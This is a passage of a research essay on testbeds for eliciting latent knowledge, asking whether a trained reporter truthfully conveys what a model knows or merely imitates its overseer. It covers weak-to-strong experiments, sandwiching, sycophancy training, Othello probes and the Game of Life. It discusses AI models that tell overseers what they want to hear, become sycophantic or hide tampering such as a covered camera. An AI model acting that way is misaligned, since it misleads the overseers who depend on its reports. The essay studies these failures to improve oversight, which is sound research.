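The crossover example suggests one such measurement. Experimenters could make a model's concepts gradually stranger and track three things: a method's score, the size of the smallest reporter that still answers correctly, and the size of one that merely imitates the overseer. Existing results with linear probes provide a data point at the easy end of that range. They support the optimists' view of models that store familiar facts in familiar ways, but they don't show how quickly translation gets harder as concepts become stranger.

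The 2021 report advises anyone who has to use a powerful AI at short notice to train many reporters with different data and penalties, and to treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. That way, only one reporter has to notice a given problem. Christiano and colleagues thought this could plausibly work in practice for straightforward ontology mismatches, but were much more pessimistic about predictors that run learning or planning processes internally. They were unsure whether mismatched concepts made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%.

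## Withholding labels that experts could give

Experimenters can know more than an overseer without planting anything in a model. They choose a field in which a few experts know the answers, and they keep those experts out of training. A less knowledgeable stand-in overseer labels what they can judge, and a reporter learns from those labels. The experts then score the reporter's answers to the remaining questions. Withheld labels are the correct answers the experts could have given during training but the experimenters saved for scoring.

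The overseer in this design really does lack the experts' knowledge, so a human simulator has real mistakes to reproduce. The model also acquired its knowledge in ordinary training rather than in a short round of fine-tuning, which might leave a planted fact unusually easy to find. But other people know what the overseer doesn't, and the model has probably read what they wrote.

### French sentences with one category held out

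In Christiano's French experiment, from *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, the model has seen few translations. Its English-speaking overseers can use a textbook to check its answers about grammar and a dictionary to check those about word meanings, but they cannot check its answers about tone.

The model has presumably learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. Training has therefore rewarded it for using all three kinds of knowledge in its predictions, but for answering accurately about only two. Christiano wants to find out whether it will also answer accurately about tone without being trained to. Bilingual speakers score those answers at the end. Because tone may be harder than grammar, he suggests comparing two models on the same category, only one of which was trained to answer questions about it.

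He deliberately uses only three to five categories, although models usually generalise better from more varied examples. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. Some questions fool careful people unless they do a thorough analysis, and there may be others that nobody ever gets right. The overseer of a powerful AI would have seen only two or three such jumps in difficulty before having to trust the model across the last one.

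Christiano guessed that training on grammar and meanings alone would fail, but thought it much more likely to work if the overseers also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Someone who asks whether the author is angry or sad can reject "*en colère* means 'angry'" without knowing any French, because it doesn't answer the question. A reply that a certain word suggests sadness is the right kind of answer, though it may be false. After this training, the model either gives true answers about tone or makes up plausible ones, and training it to be truthful about grammar and meanings might make true answers more likely.

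Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. A commenter's very rough estimate was a more than 80% chance of a negative result, though he said much depends on what counts as success. Christiano thought that if the scheme worked, one of its two parts would probably have been enough alone. The commenter gave plausibility training alone less than a 1% chance of working, because rewarding plausible outputs tends to produce outputs that are merely plausible. Christiano replied that nobody had seriously tried it, for instance by asking several questions about one text and checking that the answers agreed.

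A partial failure would be hard to interpret. Another commenter imagined a model that gives coherent but wrong answers about tone 17% of the time after plausibility training, compared with 10% for a model trained on correct answers. But training on correct answers also teaches a model more about tone and what people mean by the word, so the difference might have nothing to do with honesty. Christiano said he would tentatively count this as a negative result.

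Even a clear failure wouldn't have shown that the model was simulating its overseers. Christiano didn't expect systems like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to tell people what they want to hear. He expected more mundane failures of generalisation first. If those didn't happen either, he would treat telling people what they want to hear as the main remaining reason for pessimism.

### People who know less than their assistant

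Cotra, who co-wrote the SmartVault report, proposed sandwiching, a more general version of this design, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). In her example, a large language model has memorised more medical research than any clinician, along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training must try to get only sound advice from it, without consulting a clinician or a medical book.

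*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and then the experts check whether it does. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that non-experts can use correctly on the first attempt, because no one will be able to correct them once a model knows more than the best experts.

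The researchers ran a simplified version in which people could only chat with the model. One group answered exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. The other answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each story, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
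|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

These scores are out of date, since the model is from 2022. They also come from only four people per task, answering 100 questions in each condition. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who did so well unaided that the model could add little.

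With the stories, one participant found it most reliable to ask the model for a quotation and then look it up. With the exams, participants asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between to spot inconsistencies. But they sometimes accepted confident-sounding false claims because they knew too little to check them. On the 84 exam questions where the group's vote reached maximum confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

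People in the story task had the concepts they needed but lacked time. A reader who is given the right quotation understands it at once. The SmartVault's owner couldn't rely on this if the evidence of a theft existed only in terms no human had learned. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no overseer of a superhuman system could. This seems to have helped them very little, since their average accuracy rose by 0.7% between the first half of the assisted questions and the second.

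### Weak models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow, so Burns and colleagues used a weak model as the overseer. The overseer trains on correct answers and then labels a new set of questions, making some mistakes. A much stronger model, the student, trains on those labels. Another copy of the strong model trains on correct answers to show how well the student could have done. The share of the gap recovered is how much of the difference between the overseer's score and this copy's score the student makes up.

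These results are from 2023 and come from earlier generations of models, but later work still builds on them. When the weakest overseer supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about 25% of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest overseers, but sometimes more than 40% when overseer and student were closer in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

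A small change to the training raised the 25% on language tasks to nearly 80%. The researchers let the student partly trust itself:

loss = (1 − α) × error against the overseer's label + α × error against the student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current guess, rounded to yes or no. The weight α rises to 0.75 for the largest students, so training penalizes a confident student only lightly for contradicting its overseer.

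Encouraging confidence helps if the truth is what comes most naturally to the student. EleutherAI, a research group that studies open models, describes a risk in a related method that repeatedly retrains a student on its own answers. After enough rounds, the student might settle on whatever was most salient to it, even if that was unrelated to the original task. If what people believe is most salient to a future model, encouraging confidence could make it a better human simulator.

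Burns and colleagues call this difference between their students and future models "imitation saliency". Their large students were surprisingly bad at copying a small model's mistakes, and the largest students copied the fewest. Training on human writing, however, gives a model a lot of practice at predicting what people will say.

To see how much this matters, the researchers built overseers that each used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their errors exactly. The students did little better than their overseers. When the researchers replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the students were substantially more accurate than their labels. The 80% figure therefore depends partly on the kind of mistakes that small models make, and human mistakes may be much easier to learn.

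### Whether the student already knew

A student can beat its overseer without revealing much hidden knowledge. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two explanations: the student may have knowledge the overseer lacks, or it may use their shared knowledge more efficiently. The student resembles a predictor that knows about a theft only in the first case.

The overseer may also know things that the student doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that a student that gets 60% of questions right can train on labels that are 70% correct and end up at 75% because the two models know different things and training combines them. It studied this complementary knowledge in 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. In a test of honest reporting, it would make sense to score the questions that the overseer got wrong separately,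 since the reporter can't get those answers from its labels.

Two theoretical papers give more weight to what the student learned before it received the overseer's labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives conditions under which weak labels bring out a feature that the strong model already has, while leaving its knowledge of other tasks intact. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that weak-to-strong generalization requires pretraining, and supports this with tests on hundreds of model snapshots from different stages of training. Those tests mostly concern judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the theory replaces pretraining with a much simpler statistical procedure, so neither the tests nor the theory establishes what happens with unfamiliar concepts.

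EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment in 2024 with open models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The larger model beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. Methods meant to improve on ordinary training mostly failed. Encouraging confidence did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is only weak evidence of a real benefit, and probes did worse on many. The larger model's advantage over its supervisor seems robust, but the large improvement from encouraging confidence hasn't clearly carried over to smaller models.

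EleutherAI also points out that someone has to verify that a model has generalised as intended. Because results varied so much between tasks, this requires better answers than the ordinary overseer's, and in these experiments the withheld labels provide them.

### What the model has already read

Pretraining leakage is the main weakness of withheld labels. Christiano worries about leakage of honest behavior as well as facts. Pretraining data contains many examples of people honestly explaining French sentences in English, and presumably far fewer of people convincingly making up explanations of French they don't understand. Pretraining therefore favors honest explanations of French, but this advantage would disappear for knowledge that no human has ever explained.

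His preferred remedy is for the model to get the knowledge from somewhere other than text. A model could learn to play the strategy video game StarCraft without reading about it, and then learn to explain to a person what is happening. Or one model could learn both English and the board game Go. Experimenters would train it to answer some kinds of questions about a position, such as what the opponent will do next, and hold out others, such as whether a group of stones can avoid capture.

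The difficulty is connecting the game to the language. One participant in the post's discussion worried that if the two parts of the model met only at a very high level, the model couldn't talk about individual stones in English. Christiano suggested that the part that plays Go could produce a list of numbers for each of the board's 361 points, which the language part could read alongside the question. A reporter built this way would have to learn which words go with which numbers, a task much closer to the SmartVault problem than explaining French is.

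Christiano also mentions translating technical language that most bilingual people don't know. He suggests this to address a different worry, that the line between grammar and tone may not resemble the line between what people can and can't answer. Using technical language makes the overseer's ignorance more realistic, but it does less to prevent leakage, because engineers write glossaries of technical terms.

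The experiment with AlexNet and DINO in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* avoids this kind of leakage. The researchers left two DINO networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on their activations. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The stronger DINO network reached 64.2% when trained with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so AlexNet's labels recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy with correct labels. For the weaker DINO network, they recovered 57.8% of the corresponding gap. But a linear classifier could find these categories, so the experiment provides little evidence about stranger concepts.

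Another possible remedy is to filter the training data. For the French experiment, developers would keep novels and letters in French, from which a model can learn tone, and remove everything that explains French tone in English. Suppose a training set has 500 million documents, and one in 10,000 contains such an explanation. A filter that catches 99% of those 50,000 documents still leaves 500, which might be enough for a large model to learn from. The filter would also have to catch explanations that never use the word "tone".

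If the filtered model answered questions about tone correctly, experimenters wouldn't know whether honesty had generalised or the filter had missed some explanations of tone. They could test the filter by adding an invented term to some of the documents it should remove. If the trained model could define the term, the filter must have missed some of those documents. They would also need to check that the model still uses tone to predict French, because otherwise a poor score might only mean that filtering had removed the knowledge along with the explanations.

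Held-out knowledge can also leak after pretraining. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) considers models that write out their reasoning during reinforcement learning. Such a model might mention held-out knowledge while working on a training question, get the answer right, and be rewarded for using what the experimenters meant to save for the test. In the French experiment, this could happen if the model commented on tone while answering a grammar question. The researchers used different prefixes for prompts about the training material and prompts about the test material, which kept the model's reasoning within the set the question came from.

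### Overseers from the past

Models trained only on old text could provide a more natural gap. An overseer trained on nothing written after 1850 would label questions about epidemics as an educated person of the time might, sometimes attributing disease to bad air. Its mistakes would be systematic and well explained, like those of human overseers. A modern student model could probably imitate them easily because its training data includes many old books, so they would test imitation more fairly than a small model's errors would.

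But it wouldn't prevent leakage, because the student would also have read modern medicine. Experimenters would have to restrict the student too, for example by training it on the same old books plus modern tables of who fell ill, where they lived and which well they used. If it learned to predict new cases, it might have learned something like the idea of waterborne infection without reading anyone's account of it. The experimenters could then ask it, in words the old books contain, whether boiling the water would prevent the next case, which a modern epidemiologist would know.

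This is closer to an undiscovered concept than anything in the French experiment, because nobody whose writing the model was trained on had it. But modern knowledge can still get into the training data in many ways, such as through new prefaces to old books or books with wrong dates. Even a table with a column for wells provides a hint, since whoever designed it knew that water mattered. There is also much less old text than modern text, so the model might be too weak to learn the pattern or to answer clearly.

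### Describing the overseer to the model

An overseer's labels may improve with better tools or more time, and a model could learn from how they change. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues attach a description of the evaluator to every training example. After training, they give the model a description of a better evaluator than any in the training examples. For the SmartVault, the training descriptions might range from a person with one camera to a person with ten, and the description given after training would be of a person who can see everything in the room.

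In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for an article under the label "UNBIASED". An automated judge rated 64.8% of the model's responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training had no labels and 49.4% when the labels were shuffled. The model scored 82.0% before any slanted training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop that occurred without them. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, so it may have favored that model's style.

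The other experiment used one-digit addition. A user proposed an answer, and the model said whether it was correct. During training, the reward for wrongly agreeing with the user was a number *s* between 0.5 and 1.5, and the description of the evaluator included *s*. The reward for correctly rejecting a wrong answer was always 1. At the end, the model received a description corresponding to *s* = 0. It wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Results varied a lot between runs, as the model learned to use the labels in six of nine and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

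This apparent extrapolation to a stricter evaluator is easier than it sounds because the reward formula already gave more reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for agreeing with it whenever *s* was below 1. The model had therefore practised honesty under the stricter half of its training descriptions, and the final description continued that pattern. The SmartVault's owner, however, would need a reporter to become honest about cases that every evaluator in its training had got wrong.

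Neither task could show whether a model reports what it knows or simulates a better evaluator. A careful person can add one-digit numbers, so a strict evaluator would give the true answer. The model also learned the meaning of "UNBIASED" from human text. A description such as "an evaluator who understands what you understand" would be a better test of unfamiliar concepts, but it's much less clear what a model would do with it.

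### Extrapolating from a graded gap

Experimenters can vary the size of the gap by withholding labels. Christiano suggested training a model on French sentences up to an eighth-grade reading level and testing it on college-level ones. Experimenters could also use overseers with different amounts of expertise, or models whose training text stops at different dates. They could then plot a reporter's score against the size of the gap and extrapolate towards cases that no expert can label.

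The numbers in this example are invented. An expert in French contract law has ten years of study, and four overseers have nine, eight, seven and six. Each overseer trains a reporter, and the expert scores all four reporters on the same 1,000 yes/no questions. A reporter trained on the expert's own labels gets 95% right.

| Gap in years of study | Overseer correct | Reporter correct | Share of the gap recovered |
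|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 94.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 91.1% | 74% |
| 3 | 70% | 87.0% | 68% |
| 4 | 60% | 81.7% | 62% |

The share falls by six points for each year of the gap, so a straight line predicts 38% at eight years. A curve in which each year's share is 91.9% of the previous year's also fits all four rows to within half a point, and it predicts 44%. The experimenters could check these predictions by recruiting an overseer with two years of study. Nobody in this experiment could check the predictions at twenty years, which are 16% for the curve and −34% for the line. A negative share means that the reporter would do worse than its overseer.

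The data would also be noisier than the table suggests, especially where the gap is small, and small gaps are the easiest to arrange. With 1,000 questions, the reporter's 94.0% has a standard error of about 0.75 points. That makes the share uncertain by about 15 percentage points in the top row, where the gap is only five points wide, but by about 3.5 in the bottom row. Mallen and colleagues had this problem with their questions about capital cities, where the floor and ceiling were only 0.04 apart and their best probe's share was −103%.

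Asking more questions would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't help if the reporter changes its method beyond the last point. In the earlier example of a complexity penalty, the honest reporter had the lower penalty up to a certain degree of strangeness and the higher one after it. A score can decline smoothly up to such a threshold and then drop to the overseer's level.

Chess provides a real example of a gain that doesn't extend to the hardest problems. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with difficulty ratings below cutoffs between 800 and 1300. The ratings are based on how people perform on the puzzles online. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more, but did slightly worse on the hardest puzzles than before the training. Tests only up to 1500 would have given little reason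 to expect this decline. Mistaken labels don't explain it either, since every training solution was correct.

The scale can also mislead because beginners' material is probably more common online than advanced material, so leakage may be greatest where the gap is small. Part of the decline in the table could then come from the model having been trained on fewer explanations, rather than from its concepts being stranger. Experimenters could check this by repeating the measurement on filtered text and seeing whether the slope changes.

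It is also unclear where a model with alien concepts would lie on the scale. Nobody has studied a concept that all humans lack, so years of study can't place the model, and reading level measures difficulty for people. The date of the text is somewhat better, because today's overseers have a place on that scale. If reporters trained by overseers from 1850, 1900 and 1950 all stayed honest about what people learned in the following fifty years, that would be some reason to trust a reporter trained by people today about the next fifty years. But people made all of those later discoveries, and a model that learned by prediction may have concepts that human science would never have reached.

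## Simulated worlds and games where the answers can be computed

Experimenters don't need an expert to supply the correct answers if they build the world themselves. They can write a program that simulates a small world, record what a sensor in it would show, and train a model to predict the recordings. The program tracks everything that happens, so they can compute the answer to any question they can define in terms of the world's state. If the recordings contain no human language, pretraining leakage isn't a concern. Training rewards the model for accurate predictions, whatever concepts it uses to make them.

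It is less clear whether such a model ends up with unfamiliar concepts, and how anyone would know if it did.

### A world made of cells

Christiano and colleagues' story about the diamond is imprecise in many ways, so they worked through a world like this on paper. They chose mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

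The people in this example can see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Recording the full state of a block would take a million bits, while the count takes about 20.

People have worked out a list of objects from these counts. A "D" has size five and moves diagonally, and a "B" has size three and moves back and forth. When two objects collide, they become "Active", a catch-all term for anything that grows and shrinks in a confusing way. People believe something Active turns into an "A", an object of size four, on 5% of steps. Their rules involve chance, although the world is actually deterministic.

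The predictor has learned the real rules. It assigns a probability to every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that would have produced different counts, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. It then predicts the next counts from the remaining histories.

Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time. What people call a D is in fact a particular pattern of five live cells. The direct translator looks for this pattern at that place and time in each of the predictor's histories, then adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The human simulator gives the answer a person would infer from the counts.

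As an example with invented numbers, suppose three histories fit the counts. Two of them, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, contain a real D. In the third, with a probability of 0.7, an elaborate machine made of cells changes the counts just as a D would. The direct translator answers 30%. A person who has never come across such a machine might be 99% sure that it's a D, so the human simulator answers 99%.

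The correct translation is unusually clear here, because the experimenters know exactly which cells make up a D. This also lets Christiano and colleagues show how the translator could become more complex than the simulator as the patterns get larger. But they assume that the predictor has learned the cells. A real network that received only 20 bits about each million cells might predict better by learning rules about objects, much as the people did, which would leave little mismatch to study. Experimenters could avoid this by showing the model the whole grid and the overseer only the counts.

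Even a network given every cell may not learn the rules exactly. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, trained networks on worlds of 8 by 8 cells. Each world follows a table of 18 entries, which gives a cell's next state for every combination of its current state and number of live neighbours. There are 2^18 (262,144) such tables, including the Game of Life. Given eight frames, the network predicts the next eight. A prediction counts as correct only if all 512 cells are right. On unfamiliar tables, a standard convolutional network got 96.3% of the cells right but only 18.9% of the full predictions.

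When the same kind of network trained on the Game of Life alone, all of its predictions were correct. A testbed with one fixed set of rules therefore looks feasible, and experimenters can check that the model has mastered the rules before testing a reporter. They would need to check whole predictions rather than individual cells, because if a model got 99.9% of cells right and its errors were independent, about two in five predictions would still contain a mistake. If a reporter then gave a wrong answer about a D, experimenters would have trouble telling whether the reporter had mistranslated the model or the model had been wrong about the cells.

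### Finding a glider by what it explains

The direct translator in this example needs someone to supply the pattern of cells for a D, which the people in that world don't know. ARC later used the Game of Life to illustrate a way to pick out something inside a model without describing it. The five-cell pattern that players call a glider reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

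This time, scientists have two sensors, A and B, on a diagonal 25 cells apart. Each reports whether its cell is alive, which is true on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would report a live cell and B would report one 100 steps later on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. This actually happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, but they don't know what it consists of.

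The scientists train a model that reproduces the correlation. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, runs the rules, and outputs the state of the two sensor cells. They then search for the reason its outputs are correlated. Treating all cells as independent gives no correlation. A better argument is that the five cells of a glider sometimes form by chance in the right place, and that sometimes nothing blocks the glider. A rough estimate on this basis gives a rate of 0.004%, which is still too low but 40 times the rate for independent sensors.

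When both sensors fire in a new case, the method checks whether the events in the argument happened inside the model. If a glider formed and crossed the gap, the argument explains the signal; otherwise, something else caused it. ARC hopes to automate these steps so that nobody has to understand the argument. This would be very useful with unfamiliar concepts, since the scientists identify the glider by its effects without having to say what it is.

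But suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and some other mechanism accounts for the rest. If the scientists used an explanation that includes both mechanisms, they would count cases of either one as gliders. They could instead count a case as a glider only if every explanation of at least 99.9% of the correlation covers it. An explanation that mentions only gliders meets this threshold and doesn't cover cases caused by the other mechanism, so the scientists would reject those cases.

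This stricter rule also rejects some real gliders. If the explanation starts with gliders forming by chance at the start, it doesn't cover one that came from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. ARC's possible fix is for the scientists to look for explanations that cover both the correlation in the training data and why A and B each fired in the new case. ARC hopes that any such explanation would have to include a glider passing through A, wherever it came from. If the sensors fired for unrelated reasons, an explanation could cover each of them separately.

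ARC wasn't sure this would work. For example, someone could restrict an explanation to cases where some irrelevant cell is dead. If that cell was rarely alive in the training data, the explanation would still cover nearly all of it, but any new case with the cell alive would look suspicious.

The sensors in this example are also outside the simulated world, so nothing in it can tamper with them. More realistic sensors would themselves be patterns of cells, and another pattern could interfere with them, as a thief might cover a camera.

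Experimenters could score this method in a simulated world, because the program records whether a glider crossed. Finding the explanation is harder. A person can write it in a sentence for this simulated world, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a network with trillions of parameters.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

Researchers have studied real models in the simpler world of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs it traps in a line between itself and another of the player's discs.

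Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of the squares played and learned to predict the next one. Nobody told it that there was a board or that discs could flip. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% for a model trained without any games that began with one particular opening, so memorising games can't explain the result.

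The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they achieved on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which had an extra layer, got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

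Eleven months later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reported a linear representation in the same model. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than what colour it was.

| Probe | Labels for each square | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
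|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | – | 0.4% |

Some simple algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, then

colour = *m* × *t*

A linear probe can add *m* and *t* with any weights, but it can't multiply them. Since the turns alternate, *m* alone gives almost no information about colour, but the probe can still find the empty squares. On average over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that found all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 27% of squares. The linear probes for colour had apparently learned little more than which squares were empty.

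The model also uses the encoding that Nanda and colleagues found. To change a disc from "theirs" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction to the model's activations, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged.

Later studies have supported the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a single-layer model encodes "mine" and "yours" linearly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses as its baseline how much of the board a probe could predict without working out any flips. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

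This is a real but very small ontology mismatch, because everybody has the concept of "mine" and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate it into colour at once. Yet someone who had tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the model barely kept track of the discs.

Encouragingly, the nonlinear probes bridged the gap before anyone knew what it was. They needed only correct labels and an extra layer, which suggests that people can sometimes build a reporter without understanding the model's concepts. But Li and colleagues had correct labels for every kind of position, whereas the SmartVault's owner has them only for easy cases.

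Experimenters could make the game more like the SmartVault by using an overseer program that labels the board as if discs never flipped. Its labels would be right for every disc that still showed its original colour. The experimenters could train a reporter on those discs alone and then ask it about the others. A direct translator would give the current colour, while a human simulator would give the original one. They could run the test once with colour labels and once with "mine" and "theirs" to see whether even this small mismatch affects which reporter training finds.

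### Good orbits, bad forces

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated planets orbiting their suns. On new orbits, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

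The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the force on a planet. They reasoned that a model that already worked with masses and distances should learn this easily, but its answers were poor. When they searched for formulas to fit its answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

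In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that he and his colleagues were asking whether models had so far made the leap from predicting to understanding, not whether they ever could.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The model therefore had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token had an R² of about 0.86, and a model can't reliably calculate a force without accurate distances.

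Liu and colleagues trained new models on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise so that the models would learn to handle their own errors. They also varied how many past positions the models received as input. The table shows how well linear probes could recover two sets of quantities from the models' activations.

| Past positions the model sees | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
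| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given two positions seems to calculate forces, as Newton would, while one given a hundred seems to fit an ellipse and follow the curve, as Kepler would. Models given more positions also made more accurate long-range predictions, because noise affects a fitted ellipse less than a calculated force. So training a model to predict better can lead it away from the explanation physicists prefer.

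These results make it harder to conclude that a model has no coherent picture of what is going on just because it lacks the law researchers looked for, since its picture may differ from the one they expected. They don't show that the original model represented orbits as ellipses, because Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with one planet at a time and a single time interval.

Liu and colleagues found the ellipses because they thought to look for them, and they acknowledge that probing depends on knowing what to look for. Someone who had never heard of an ellipse would have seen only the R² of 0.9 for force and might have concluded that the model had roughly learned Newton's laws.

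Experimenters could vary how strange a model's concepts are by changing the number of past positions, while still asking about force. A linear probe, a simple kind of translation, leaves 0.1% of the variation in force unexplained with two positions and about 10% with a hundred. Experimenters could then test whether a reporter trained on an overseer's labels becomes more likely to imitate the overseer as the number of positions grows.

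### Having a concept and learning from it

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models, and their results are less encouraging than those from probes. They assigned each possible board a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tuned the models on a small number of examples, and checked whether the models gave the same output for different move sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70, while one with no pretraining scored 0.71.

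They also fine-tuned a model to output the whole board. Its boards often contained mistakes, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the correct one. The model seemed to have recovered just enough of the board to determine which moves were legal.

This is consistent with the work of Nanda and colleagues, whose changes to the activations show that their model uses the board to choose moves. A model can use a concept for one task and not rely on it when it learns another. Nanda and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts. From around the middle of a game, their model often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than it did the complete board.

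The reporter also has to learn a new task from limited labels, so it might not rely on a concept that a probe can find. If the model tracks only the parts of the board that affect its next move, even a direct translator will get some squares wrong.

### Whether models converge on the same concepts

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, an idea closely related to the natural abstraction hypothesis. It found that as vision and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. But people took the photographs and wrote the text those models learned from, so human concepts could explain some of the convergence, a problem that models trained on simulated worlds don't have.

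Othello provides some evidence for convergence. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, and that these features could be linked to the board with up to 99% accuracy without supervision. But all seven models are transformers that learned from lists of moves.

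The orbit models are evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. They learned from the same kind of data with the same kind of network, and changing only how much of the past they received as input was enough to make them learn ellipses instead of forces. Guo and Liu's results also show how much design choices matter. When a small transformer received the grid as one long line of cells, it got 39.1% of its Game of Life predictions completely right, and 95% of its errors were at the edges. It got all of them right when the researchers encoded each cell's row and column separately. People still influence a model trained on data without human language, because they decide how to present the world to it.

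Convergence probably depends on how much the models have in common, and may also depend on how researchers measure it. Suppose one model tracks the colour of discs and another tracks which are "mine" and "theirs". If researchers compared them only on black's turns, the two would look identical, because black discs are always "mine" on those turns. The difference would appear only if they included both players' turns.

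Models could also converge on concepts that differ from ours. The first answer key for Othello labeled pieces as black or white, but the model had learned a code that suited its task better. If every future model converged on a concept that humans lack, researchers could more easily reuse a translator from one model to the next, but they would still have to find the first translator.

### Only the solved cases are visible

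All the mismatches researchers have found in these worlds were simple once somebody noticed them. The code in Othello takes one multiplication to translate, and people have known about Kepler's ellipses for 400 years. These examples don't necessarily mean that strange representations usually turn out to be simple.

But we only know about the codes that somebody has worked out. Suppose a hundred models use unfamiliar codes, and researchers decode the ten simplest. All the published examples would be simple, whatever the other ninety were like. Most of the ninety would show up as failed probes, which people might reasonably take as signs that the models didn't have the information.

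In a simulated world, experimenters can sometimes tell whether a model lacks information or holds it in an unfamiliar form. Othello-GPT made legal moves 99.99% of the time, which it could hardly have done without tracking most of the discs that mattered. If every probe for the board had failed, that accuracy would have been good evidence that the model had the information in a form nobody had thought of. A testbed for strange concepts could deliberately look for cases where a model makes near-perfect predictions that depend on a fact, but no simple method can read that fact from the model.

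Small worlds may rarely produce knowledge in concepts humans lack. One of Guo and Liu's specialised networks predicted unfamiliar rules perfectly with only 2,600 parameters, which left little room for anything tangled. The messy mismatches that most worried Christiano and colleagues may need a world too complex for a model to calculate from its basic rules, so that the model has to rely on many overlapping regularities instead.

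A very large Game of Life might be such a world if the model received only coarse counts, and the program could still compute every answer. But the model would no longer predict almost perfectly, so if a reporter gave a wrong answer, the experimenters would struggle to tell whether the cause was a strange concept or a gap in the model's knowledge.

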